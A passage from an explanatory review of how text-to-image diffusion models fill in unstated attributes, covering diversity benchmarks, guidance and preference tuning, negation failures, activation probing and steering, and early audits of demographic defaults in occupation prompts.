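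A proper test would train several models on the same images with different captions. *EvalGIM* (2024) comes closest. It compared versions of a diffusion model trained on one image collection with its original captions, captions written by a vision-language model, or a mixture of both. The mixture did better on coverage, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model reproduces. Removing the original captions altogether hurt performance on some datasets. Captions therefore affect variety, but the comparison changed their whole style and content, so it doesn't isolate the effect of omitting a typical attribute. The results also suggest that replacing web captions with more detailed ones isn't a complete remedy.

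Later stages of development can also make a model's images less varied. Developers often tune a finished model so that its images score well with a program that predicts which images people will like. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev this way, and its example images from the standard method repeat facial features, poses and font colours.

Speeding up a model can also change its defaults. Yin and colleagues compared 14 fast models with the slower ones they were meant to replace, using prompts for 48 objects. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance between each pair's colour distributions ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. SDXL-Turbo, which also lost variety in the GRADE scores, had one of the largest shifts (0.25). The smallest was in SDXL-LCM, which had lost almost no variety. Turbo made fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while FLUX.1-schnell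 did the opposite. Stating the colour in the prompt removed 74 to 90 percent of the difference in the five cases tested. Fast models usually learn from a slower model's output, so the original captions are unlikely to explain these shifts.

Even without these extra stages, a generative model's output may be less varied than its training data. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found that samples from standard pretrained models were less varied than the models' training sets at every sample size tested, as measured by the overall similarity between images. Small training sets appeared to be part of the reason.

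### Details that one model adds and another leaves out

Different models have largely the same defaults, as they should if defaults came only from the world and the way people describe it. In the GRADE study, the largest average distance between any two models was 0.22, between Stable Diffusion 1.1 and FLUX.1-dev. Models built on the same base differed by about half that or less.

The remaining differences can be quite specific. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, a method that searches for them. CompCon gives two models the same prompts, and a vision-language model lists what appears more often in one model's images. A language model then describes the kind of prompt that brings out the difference, writes new prompts to test that description, and revises it over several rounds.

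The researchers used it to compare PixArt with SDXL-Lightning and found that both added details that weren't in the prompts. PixArt added flames to prompts about strong emotions, such as "Digital art of an enraged opera singer", and wet streets to bleak city scenes. SDXL-Lightning added circular mandala designs to serene, cosmic prompts.

Dunlap and colleagues tested CompCon on 60 cases in which they had secretly added a known difference to half the prompts. CompCon's best guess at the added attribute scored 0.60 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier method. An artificial difference is probably easier to find than a natural one, so CompCon may miss more in real comparisons. It also can't detect a default that both models share, such as drawing every cookie round.

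A comparison of newer models found similar preferences. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave prompts based on 1,000 object categories to the four open models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in June 2026. Three vision-language models then described the background of each image, which the prompts had left open. The words that best identified each model included:

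| Model | Background words |
|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Dev | window, brick |
| FLUX.2-dev | warm |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | sunlit |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | dark, green |

A simple classifier identified the right model about 71 percent of the time from the background descriptions alone, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A neural network given the images was right every time. People did much worse, averaging 63 percent when choosing between two models. A user who works with only one of these models may therefore never notice that its backgrounds tend to show brick or greenery.

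These words show how the four models differ, but they don't show how much each model's images vary. FLUX.2's backgrounds, for example, could be warmer than the others' and still include plenty of cool ones. *CSF* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to identify a model's family, with prompts such as "A photo of a savory single fruit on a dish" that don't specify the fruit.

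## Dogs, cars and aircraft by default and on request

A model that draws nearly every cookie round may still draw a star-shaped one when the prompt specifies it. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on everyday things such as dogs, cars and aircraft. Its Does-It Metric measures how diverse a model's images are by default, and its Can-It Metric measures how well the model follows explicit requests. Users can fix an unwanted default with a few extra words only if the model can act on them.

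### Two sets of prompts

The prompts come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. Teotia and colleagues chose 30 kinds of object and 31 captions for each. A language model, Llama 3.1, removed any description of the object, so that "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room". The researchers call the resulting 930 underspecified prompts *coarse*.

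The language model then added one attribute at a time to each coarse prompt, skipping combinations that sounded unnatural. The resulting 14,641 *dense* prompts cover 494 attributes, about 16 per object, grouped into types such as colour and material. The researchers left people out because how a model should depict them is a separate, normative question.

Each model made 30 images per dense prompt and the same total number from the coarse prompts. The coarse prompts are realistic because they keep the setting of the original caption, but some defaults may therefore come from the scene. For example, many living rooms have wooden tables. The GRADE study reduced this problem by also placing its objects in unlikely settings.

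### Scoring a table

For each image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that the answer to a question such as "Does this figure show a metal dining table?" is yes, a method called VQAScore. The question doesn't mention the living room, because the researchers found that the background influenced the answer.

The *attribute score* compares the average for one attribute with the average for its alternatives:

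S(prompt, a) = mean for attribute a − mean for the other attributes of the same type

Suppose the images for "A table in a living room" average 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for metal and 0.1 for glass.

| Material | Mean | Mean of the other two | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Metal | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Glass | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |

The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of the attribute scores, so a perfectly even spread would score 1. Here the average is (0.75 + 0.30 + 0.45) ÷ 3 = 0.5, which gives a Does-It score of 0.5.

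The Can-It score is the average attribute score of whatever each dense prompt requested. If images for "A glass table in a living room" averaged 0.8 for glass, 0.3 for wood and 0.1 for metal, that prompt would contribute 0.6, which is the glass score minus the 0.2 average of the other two.

The lowest possible Does-It score depends on the length of the list, which makes the score hard to interpret. If every table were wooden and the judge made no mistakes, the score would be 0.33 with a list of three materials and 0.80 with a list of ten, while normalised entropy would be 0 for both. With the benchmark's mix of lists, a model that never varied any attribute would score about 0.41.

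Uncertainty in the judge's output also raises the Does-It score and lowers the Can-It score, because similar probabilities for every material move all the attribute scores towards zero. A model whose objects are easier to recognise could therefore appear less diverse and better at following requests, even if nothing else had changed.

To check the judge, twelve participants labelled 1,200 images made from dense prompts. Their choice matched the attribute the judge scored highest more than 90 percent of the time. That attribute scored only 0.40 higher than the runner-up on average, so a Can-It score of 0.37 doesn't mean that a model followed 37 percent of requests.

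### Does a larger model lose variety?

The main comparison covers two public Stable Diffusion models (labeled LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L in the paper), FLUX.1-dev, and the proprietary model Flow-Int. All four ran at a guidance setting of 7.5.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
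| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger models follow requests better but are less diverse by default. The Does-It scores fall only slightly with size. The smallest and largest models differ by 0.030, about 5 percent of the range from 0.41 to 1, and Flow-Int and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large differ by only 0.003 despite a fourfold difference in size. Four scores unrelated to size would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

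The Can-It scores fit the claim less well. FLUX.1-dev is the largest model, but its score is much closer to Flow-Int's than to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's. The paper's abstract describes the trade-off for models from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, a range that excludes FLUX.1-dev.

The drop in diversity with size matches the GRADE results, but neither study separates size from differences in training data and design.

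### What guidance changes

The effect of guidance is easier to isolate because researchers can change the guidance setting without changing the model, as Teotia and colleagues did with Flow-Int.

| Guidance | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |

Stronger guidance made the model follow requests better and vary less by default, which is consistent with the idealised formula for guidance. Most of the change came between guidance settings of 2.0 and 5.0. Raising the setting from 5.0 to 7.5 reduced diversity by 0.007 and improved request-following by 0.006.

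Changing the guidance alone moved Flow-Int's Does-It score by 0.037, more than the gap between the most and least diverse of the four models. The models might therefore rank differently at 2.0 than at 7.5. The experiment tested only one model, and clearer objects at higher guidance may account for part of the shift in both scores.

The strength of guidance can also vary during generation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts that strong guidance early on makes whole images more alike, while strong guidance late reduces variety in fine detail. In one example, with a prompt for a futuristic city with flying cars, strong late guidance made the cars nearly identical across samples, while constant guidance left more variety in their shapes and positions. As a remedy, the paper proposes weak guidance at the start and end and strong guidance in the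 middle.

### Defaults that a request can override

When a coarse prompt mentioned an airplane, all four models drew mostly passenger aircraft. "Military" scored by far the lowest of the purposes, and "cargo" and "private" fell between it and "passenger". The models could usually draw a military airplane when a dense prompt specified one. Similarly, they strongly defaulted to wooden tables but could draw glass ones on request.

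Colour defaults can be just as strong. Stable Diffusion 2.1 varied little in the colour of its refrigerators, but it produced other colours when asked. Colours, materials, patterns and dog breeds were generally easy for all the models to produce on request, so someone who wants a poodle can usually get one by naming the breed.

Other requests failed, including some that the smaller models handled better than the largest.

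| Request | Models that struggled |
|---|---|
| Convertible car | Flow-Int |
| Empty refrigerator | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Boat on land | FLUX.1-dev |
| Dog with curly hair | FLUX.1-dev |
| Foal | FLUX.1-dev |
| Broken umbrella | Most models, FLUX.1-dev especially |
| Inverted bowl | All |

Flow-Int's Can-It score for the convertible was negative, which means its images matched other kinds of car better than the one requested. The two larger models drew convertibles well. A single average is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants a particular picture, since FLUX.1-dev is better than Flow-Int for a convertible but worse for a foal.

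### Attributes that appear only when nobody asks

Some attributes were common in images from coarse prompts but rare when the prompt specified them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large often drew birds with closed wings by default, yet did poorly on prompts for "closed-wings" birds. Flow-Int showed the same pattern with full refrigerators. Most models also did poorly when prompts specified "open" or "closed", although both states appeared in their default images.

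The models can draw these things, so the problem probably lies in connecting the words with the picture. Reporting bias may be one reason. People rarely mention that a perched bird has its wings closed, so a model would see many pictures of closed wings in training but few captions that use the phrase. The word "wings" may also make wings more prominent in the image. Teotia and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

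So a high Does-It score for an attribute doesn't reliably mean that users can control it. Someone who likes a default and adds it to the prompt to keep it could lose it instead.

### Asking for something to be absent

All four models did badly when a prompt ruled something out. They usually drew pillows and blankets on beds "without" them, wheels on suitcases "without wheels", and tusks on elephants with "no tusks".

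The automatic scores for these prompts should be treated with some caution, because the judge model also has to interpret the negation correctly. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language judges and found that all agreed less with people when a question was negative in form, such as "is the bench non-wooden?" VQAScore's agreement fell only slightly, but it was already lower than that of most other judges. DIMCIM's sample images show the unwanted pillows and tusks, so its finding doesn't rest on the scores alone.

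Elfatairy and colleagues scored their benchmark with object detectors and measurements of colour, position and depth, which let them avoid negated questions. The benchmark pairs prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and an image without a cup fails both. The researchers generated 211,200 images with 11 open model configurations, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image. Nine of the 11 did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. The exceptions were two versions of the old Stable Diffusion 1.5, which were also among the weakest overall.

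Success fell most for colour, from 85.0 percent on prompts such as "a red cup" to 31.3 percent on their negated versions. A plain request for a cup would probably produce few red ones, so mentioning red seems to cause the unwanted colour, but the benchmark has no plain prompts to confirm this. In 41.5 percent of failed statements across all categories, the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. Most of the rest involved missing objects, extra objects or positive requests that the model got wrong.

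In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) found that some closed models are somewhat better than open ones at leaving out what a prompt negates. They measured how much less visible a thing became when a prompt negated it, on a scale where 1 is perfect suppression. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, about 3.5 times the average of three open models on the same prompts. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had a similar lead, but Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

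Even 0.093 is a very low score, partly because of the automatic measurement. People and software agreed only 42 percent of the time when sorting the results into five kinds of success and failure. In the human ratings of individual images, which are easier to interpret, people still saw the negated thing in 87.3 percent of the images they checked from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The study has no comparable human ratings for the closed products.

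The three open models did somewhat better when a prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", than when it used a phrase such as "no streetlights". A better text encoder may not be enough to fix the problem with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues tried an encoder trained to handle negation in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent. The two versions also ran at different guidance settings, so the test doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

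### How closely the defaults follow the training images

Teotia and colleagues also compared a model's defaults with its training images of the same object, regardless of caption, which the GRADE study did not do. They used a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images. They used VQAScore to select training images of each object, then scored the attributes in those images the same way as in the generated ones.

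The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common in both the training images and the model's output, while wooden bowls were uncommon in both. This is good evidence that much of the model's default output reflects how often each attribute appeared in training.

The correlation doesn't show that the model reproduces those frequencies accurately. If every attribute score were twice as large in the output as in the training images, the correlation would still be perfect, even though the model would be exaggerating every default. Using the same judge for both sets of images could also raise the correlation, since any tendency to detect wood where there is none would affect both sets of scores.

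Flying birds were a clear exception. They were fairly common in the training images, but the model mostly drew perched birds unless a prompt asked for flight. Teotia and colleagues conclude that adding more pictures of an attribute may not be enough to make it appear by default.

Reporting bias could explain this case if people usually write "flying" when a bird is in flight. The settings in the coarse prompts may also have contributed, because placing a bird on a branch largely determines what it is doing. Separating these explanations would require comparing the captions of flying and perched birds, and repeating the test without the settings.

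### Tuning to human preferences

In their introduction, Teotia and colleagues say that tuning models to human preferences limits diversity, but their experiments don't test this claim. Their most diverse model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, had itself been trained further on images chosen for their aesthetics. Studies that compare the same model before and after tuning provide better evidence.

The usual method generates several images, has a reward model predict how much people would like each one, and makes the higher-scoring images more likely. A penalty, whose strength is written β, limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the distribution this process aims for:

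p(after tuning) ∝ p(before tuning) × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose a model draws two kinds of dog equally often, and the reward model gives every image of one kind a score of 0.6 and every image of the other a score of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the higher-scoring kind appears in 73 percent of images, and at β = 0.02, it appears in more than 99 percent. As β approaches zero, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring image, however small its lead.

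Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. They measured diversity with DreamSim, which scores how different two images look, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images.

| Version | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
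| Standard tuning | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| With a penalty for moving away from the original | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| With an added reward for variety and other changes | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

Standard tuning halved the Vendi score, and the usual penalty recovered little of the loss. The researchers' own method, in the last row, did better on both reward and diversity, but its diversity remained far below the original model's. The method was trained using DreamSim, so the Vendi score is the fairer check. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a similar effect, lowering the Vendi score from 79.0 to 36.9.

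These effects are large, but they concern the overall appearance of images and don't show which attributes became less varied. Vendi scores are also an imperfect substitute for people's judgement. In the study by Albuquerque and colleagues, they agreed with human comparisons of diversity about 65 percent of the time, even with well-chosen image features.

Preference tuning can also make a model worse at producing variety on request. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested tuned versions of FLUX.1-dev with 3,200 prompts that specified different faces, styles, layouts or lighting. With one standard tuning method, a measure of how many artistic styles the model covered fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Its score on GenEval, a separate test of following prompts, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. This tuning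 reduced both variety and control, whereas stronger guidance in the Flow-Int experiment reduced variety but improved control.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the reward model, which gave higher scores to smooth, glossy images even when a prompt asked for something else. Correcting for that bias during tuning raised style coverage to 0.253, above the original model's score, and lowered the GenEval score only slightly, to 0.636. The loss of variety therefore depends partly on the reward model's biases and isn't an inevitable result of using human preferences.

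It is less clear how much preference tuning explains the defaults of released models. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models released between 2022 and 2025, all at a low guidance setting of 2.0. Each model generated 100,000 pictures of 200 kinds of thing, which were used to train an image classifier that was then tested on real photographs. When prompts contained only the name of the thing, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models generally did worse, and many of the picture sets that gave weaker classifiers covered a narrow part of the variety in real photographs.

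Strong guidance is an unlikely explanation because the guidance setting was low, but the models also differ in training data, design and speed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Albuquerque and colleagues found the opposite trend when people judged named attributes in a different set of models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that detailed captions based on real photographs increased the variety of the images, especially for the models that did worst with bare names. Those models could produce much of the missing variety, but only when the prompt specified it.

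## Where and when a diffusion model settles an unstated attribute

Finished images show how often a model draws a round cookie or a perched bird, but not how a single run arrives at one. So researchers have examined a diffusion model's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, while an image is still forming. They have looked for the layers that settle an attribute the prompt leaves open, and for the point in denoising when this happens.

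### Two kinds of attention

While generating an image, the network treats the unfinished picture as a grid of patches. A *self-attention* layer updates each patch using the other patches, so one part of the picture can affect the rest. A *cross-attention* layer updates each patch using the words of the prompt. This is how the word "woman" in a prompt influences the picture, but the prompt "a person" doesn't specify a gender, so the gender has to come from somewhere else.

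Zaleska and colleagues looked for the layers where such unstated choices show up most clearly:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from prompts such as "a photo of a person".
2. An image classifier labels each finished picture, for example as a man or a woman.
3. For every layer and denoising step, a simple statistical model called a *linear probe* learns to predict the label from the activations recorded at that point.

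The probes were substantially more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the middle of the network. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the starting noise contains weak, independent cues, such as a hint of a hairstyle in one place and of lipstick in another, and that self-attention brings them into agreement. This is consistent with *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found separate internal features for short hair and moustaches. Both features affected the perceived gender of a generated face.

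Probe accuracy is only correlational evidence, because a layer where a probe can easily read gender may just be passing on what an earlier layer settled.

### Changing the choice from inside

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the picture changes. Each probe provides a direction in the space of activations that best separates two labels, such as "man" and "woman". *Steering* adds a multiple of that direction:

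H′ = H + αs

H is the layer's original activations, s is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. In the main experiments, Zaleska and colleagues steered two to four self-attention layers with |α| between 8 and 15. They did not steer during the first 15 denoising steps because the probes performed poorly there.

For each batch of images, the software picked a target at random, with equal probability for each option. The even mix therefore comes from this random draw, and the experiment tests how reliably steering produces the chosen target. Without steering, the model still has its own default.

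*Fairness discrepancy*, the measure used here, is the straight-line distance between the shares a model produces and a reference distribution, in this case equal shares. With two genders, it equals √2 times the gap between the larger share and one half. The unmodified model scored 0.564, so one gender made up about 90 percent of the images for an average prompt. Steering lowered the score to 0.087, which corresponds to a larger share of about 56 percent.

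The table compares steering with five alternatives. Fine-tuning retrains part of the model, while the others adjust activations in the middle of the network. DiffLens, the method of Shi and colleagues, first breaks these activations into narrower features, then changes only the relevant ones.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering selected self-attention layers | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
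| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |

Steering came third on every attribute, but each method that beat it on one attribute did much worse on another. Averaged over all three attributes, steering and DiffLens are almost tied, at 0.162 and 0.165. DiffLens scored better on image quality for gender and age, while steered images matched their prompts slightly better. Small gaps in the table mean little because Zaleska and colleagues took the other methods' figures from the earlier paper by Shi and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods.

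Steering after self-attention layers worked better than steering after cross-attention layers in the same blocks of the network. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.085 against 0.365 for gender, 0.273 against 0.612 for age, and 0.298 against 0.428 for race. This is causal evidence that self-attention layers are a good place to change an unstated attribute.

Fine-tuning did not show the same advantage, since retraining self-attention layers worked better for gender but retraining cross-attention layers worked better for age and race. The best place to intervene therefore seems to depend on the method. None of the retrained models came close to equal shares.

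### Is an unstated choice a separate process?

Zaleska and colleagues argue that the network uses different mechanisms for unstated and stated attributes. They trained probes to tell whether activations came from a prompt that left the attribute open or one that stated it, such as "a photo of a man". Accuracy on new images ranged from 57 to 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But different prompts give the network different inputs at every step, so some difference in the activations is unsurprising even if the mechanism is the same.

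However, they also found that probes trained on prompts that named the gender steered the model about as well as probes trained on prompts that left it open, with scores of 0.087 and 0.089. The same direction in the activations seems to work for both kinds of prompt, although the probes trained on open prompts changed the rest of the image less.

A prompt can also influence an attribute without stating it. *FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of text-to-video models, found that a text encoder groups occupation names by gender even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. It identifies the text pathway as the main source of demographic bias in those models. But a face generator studied by Shi and colleagues, which takes no text, still produced about seven women for every three men.

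These findings are compatible if the prompt and the training data set the probability of each outcome, the noise determines which outcome a particular run produces, and self-attention makes the rest of the image consistent with that outcome. The probe results for "a photo of a person" mostly concern the role of self-attention. They don't show that the text has no effect on the probabilities for "a photo of a nurse".

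Zaleska and colleagues also tried steering on newer models. In FLUX, steering ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61 to 98 percent, or the share of men from 39 to 95 percent. In SDXL, they steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 best of the 70 self-attention layers succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded 91 percent of the time but damaged the pictures much more. The result for random layers suggests that the choice is spread fairly widely through the network, even if some layers give better control. In another SDXL example, the same method changed a dog's pose.

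### What activations reveal at each step

A linear probe can predict only what it was trained to predict. Yamamoto and colleagues instead trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer ordinary questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 image generations. Some questions were about details stated in the prompt, and others were about details it left open, such as the colour of a letter.

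They trained separate versions for steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step process. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at step 6, according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a second automatic judge.

| Basis for the answer | Stated details | Unstated details |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations from a different image | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| The unfinished picture, shown to a vision-language model | 24.0 | 43.5 |
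| The correct activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

At step 6, the activations already contain much information about the finished image that is hard to see in the unfinished picture. The 35.9 percent score from the question alone is a useful baseline. Yamamoto and colleagues had removed the most guessable questions, but the language model had still trained on a very large number of images generated by Stable Diffusion, so it had probably learned some of that model's defaults and could guess from them.

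Accuracy on unstated details tended to rise at steps 13 and 21, while accuracy on stated details stayed roughly level. The gains differed by type of detail:

| Change from step 6 to step 21 | Details |
|---|---|
| Small gain, so readable early | Layout, whether an object is present, lighting, viewpoint |
| Large gain, so readable later | Texture, exact identity of objects, clothing and hair, colour |

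For "a dog in a park", the dog's position and the direction of the light would therefore be readable before the dog's breed or the colour of its collar. This ordering is also a correlation. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer at step 6 could mean that the information isn't there yet or that the language model can't extract it.

To check that their reader had learned something the image model uses, they trained a small set of added weights to change Stable Diffusion's activations until the reader gave a desired answer, such as "a pencil sketch". They tried this with eight attributes that the prompts left open, mostly artistic styles, along with lighting and rain. When the rest of the image had to stay very similar, the method succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for an existing method, Concept Sliders. When more change was allowed, the figures were 81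 and 76 percent.

This is causal evidence that the reader tracks features that affect the picture, but it doesn't show when the model settles them. The training used activations from step 6, while the added weights acted at all 28 steps. The researchers also chose the strength of the change on the same 32 prompts they used to report success, which probably inflates the results for every method somewhat.

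In a second causal test, the researchers used the reader to rank 1,375 small parts of the network by their effect on an attribute. They then ran the model twice with the same noise, once for a red door and once for a blue door, and copied the output of the top-ranked parts from one run into the other. Across door colour and four other attributes, copying four parts changed the attribute in 56 percent of cases, and copying 32 changed it in 86 percent. Copying the same numbers of random parts changed it in 8 and 13 percent of cases.

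Most of those prompts stated the attribute, so a smaller follow-up is more relevant here. Yamamoto and colleagues used prompts that mentioned a door but not its colour, and trained changes to eight parts of the network to make the door blue. This worked in 33 percent of images with the parts ranked highest for door colour, 25 percent with parts ranked highest for a different attribute, and 10 percent with random parts. The top-ranked parts matter, but they don't control the colour by themselves.

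The researchers list two main limits. They trained each reader only once, on a single image model, because of the cost, and they used language models as judges without checking their judgments against people's.

### Switching the prompt partway through

Researchers can causally test when a model settles an attribute by changing the prompt during a run. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started with prompts such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at different steps. If a late switch still produces an old person, the person's age was open to change at that point. They repeated this for about 800 combinations of attribute and setting on five open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

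Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became hard to change early in the run, age and gender in the middle, and accessories last. Adding an accessory still worked half the time with about 41 percent of the run left in SDXL and 53 percent left in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In general, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX settled attributes earlier than the older designs.

The result for colour may conflict less than it seems to with that of Yamamoto and colleagues, who found colour among the details that became readable later. Much of their gain for colour came between steps 6 and 13, and at step 13 the picture was still about three-quarters noise. Sammani and colleagues also asked only about the colour of a table, which covers a large area, while Yamamoto and colleagues included hats and hair. Finally, an attribute can be settled before a reader can detect it.

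The setting also mattered, since a baby could be added to a playground later in the run than to a bus stop. Female football players and male cashiers had to be introduced earlier than male players and female cashiers, the more typical genders for those jobs. A default therefore affects how late in the run an alternative can be introduced, as well as how often it appears.

A word added near the end has few steps left in which to act, so it may have no effect even if the attribute is still unsettled. The reverse test, which starts with the attribute in the prompt and later removes it, usually stopped working considerably earlier. The point at which a choice seems to "lock in" therefore depends partly on whether the test adds the attribute or removes it.

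In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence from the early steps when they tested four open models with prompts for a man or a woman in a given job. The first steps fixed the layout, and when the prompt switched from one gender to the other after those steps, as few as half the images showed the second gender. *Debias Anything* (2026) also states that gender is determined in the first phases of generation, but bases this on earlier theory.

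Zaleska and colleagues' probes, by contrast, could barely detect gender in the early steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The probes used activations averaged over the whole picture, which removes information about where things are. Early cues about gender may lie partly in the layout, so this method could easily miss them.

### How entropy marks the moment

Physicists who study diffusion models use the term *speciation* for the point where a noisy image becomes committed to one kind of picture. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) tracks speciation with entropy, which here measures how uncertain the final outcome is, given the current noisy image.

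If a dog's coat is equally likely to be dark or pale when the image is pure noise, the entropy is 1 bit. When the noisy image makes one outcome 90 percent likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99 percent it is 0.08 bits. The attribute becomes fixed during the part of denoising where entropy, averaged over many runs, falls fastest.

The simplest version of the theory explains why this stretch can be short. Suppose each outcome is a bell-shaped cloud of images around its own average. The important quantity is

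λ = (distance between the two averages)² ÷ variance around each average

The variance includes the noise, so λ grows as the noise shrinks. The log of the odds in favour of the correct outcome then has a mean of λ/2 and a variance of λ, which gives the chance that a noisy image looks more like the wrong outcome:

| λ | Chance of resembling the wrong outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 4 | 16% |
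| 16 | 2% |
| 100 | less than one in a million |

Nearly all the uncertainty disappears as λ rises from well below 1 to well above it. The formula also suggests why the model settles layout and large areas of colour first. The squared distance sums the differences over the whole picture, so a change that covers ten times as many pixels has ten times the λ at the same noise level and can emerge through roughly three times as much noise.

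A trained network doesn't output these probabilities directly, so Handke and colleagues estimated them by giving the network the same noisy image with two different prompts and checking which prompt's estimate better matched the next denoising step. They added up this evidence over the run to get the probability of each outcome. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared "a wooden chair" with versions of the prompt that added a detail. Entropy fell early when the detail was blue walls or black and white, and later when it was a window or a cat.

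All of these details were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't directly measure an unstated choice. It also gave each pair of prompts equal starting odds, whereas a default starts with unequal odds. If 95 percent of a model's dogs have dark coats, the entropy of coat color at pure noise is only 0.29 bits, and the evidence for a pale coat has to overcome odds of 19 to 1. This would help explain why Sammani and colleagues had to introduce unusual combinations earlier.

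To apply the method to a dog's breed, researchers would need a way to recognise the breed in partly denoised images. Handke and colleagues propose separate feature detectors for this kind of task. They also warn that a small prompt change can alter more of the picture than intended, especially in an old model that draws fine details badly.

The guidance tests used a different model, which generates images from category labels instead of text. Applying guidance throughout the run moved much of the fall in entropy to earlier, noisier steps. If the same happens with text prompts, stronger guidance would leave less time to change an unstated attribute.

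### Open models and closed products

These experiments all used open models, because they require access to activations or control over individual denoising steps. The order in which attributes settle is the finding most likely to hold for closed diffusion models. Sammani and colleagues saw much the same order in five models with different designs, and the entropy argument depends more on noise and the differences between images than on the particular network.

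The finding about self-attention is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which process words and image patches together in joint attention layers and so have no separate cross-attention layers to compare. In the nearest equivalent, Yamamoto and colleagues split each layer's contribution into a part from the words and a part from the image. The words' share fell during denoising, which fits the idea that the model increasingly builds on what the image already contains.

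None of these studies tested an autoregressive generator, so they don't show whether such a model also settles layout before colour.

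## When a default becomes harmful

If a prompt doesn't specify a doctor's gender, the model fills it in by the same process it uses for the colour of a dog's coat. A *harmful default* is a default attribute that misleads people, or demeans or erases a group, when it recurs across many images. The complaint about doctors is that men appear too often. This assumes some idea of how often they should appear, which is harder to establish than how often they do.

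### The first audits of job prompts

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and made 100 images for each. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to check whether each face was closer to an average male or female face, and whether it was closest to an average white, Black or Asian one. By this measure, every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman, and 99 percent of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56 percent of those working in the US.

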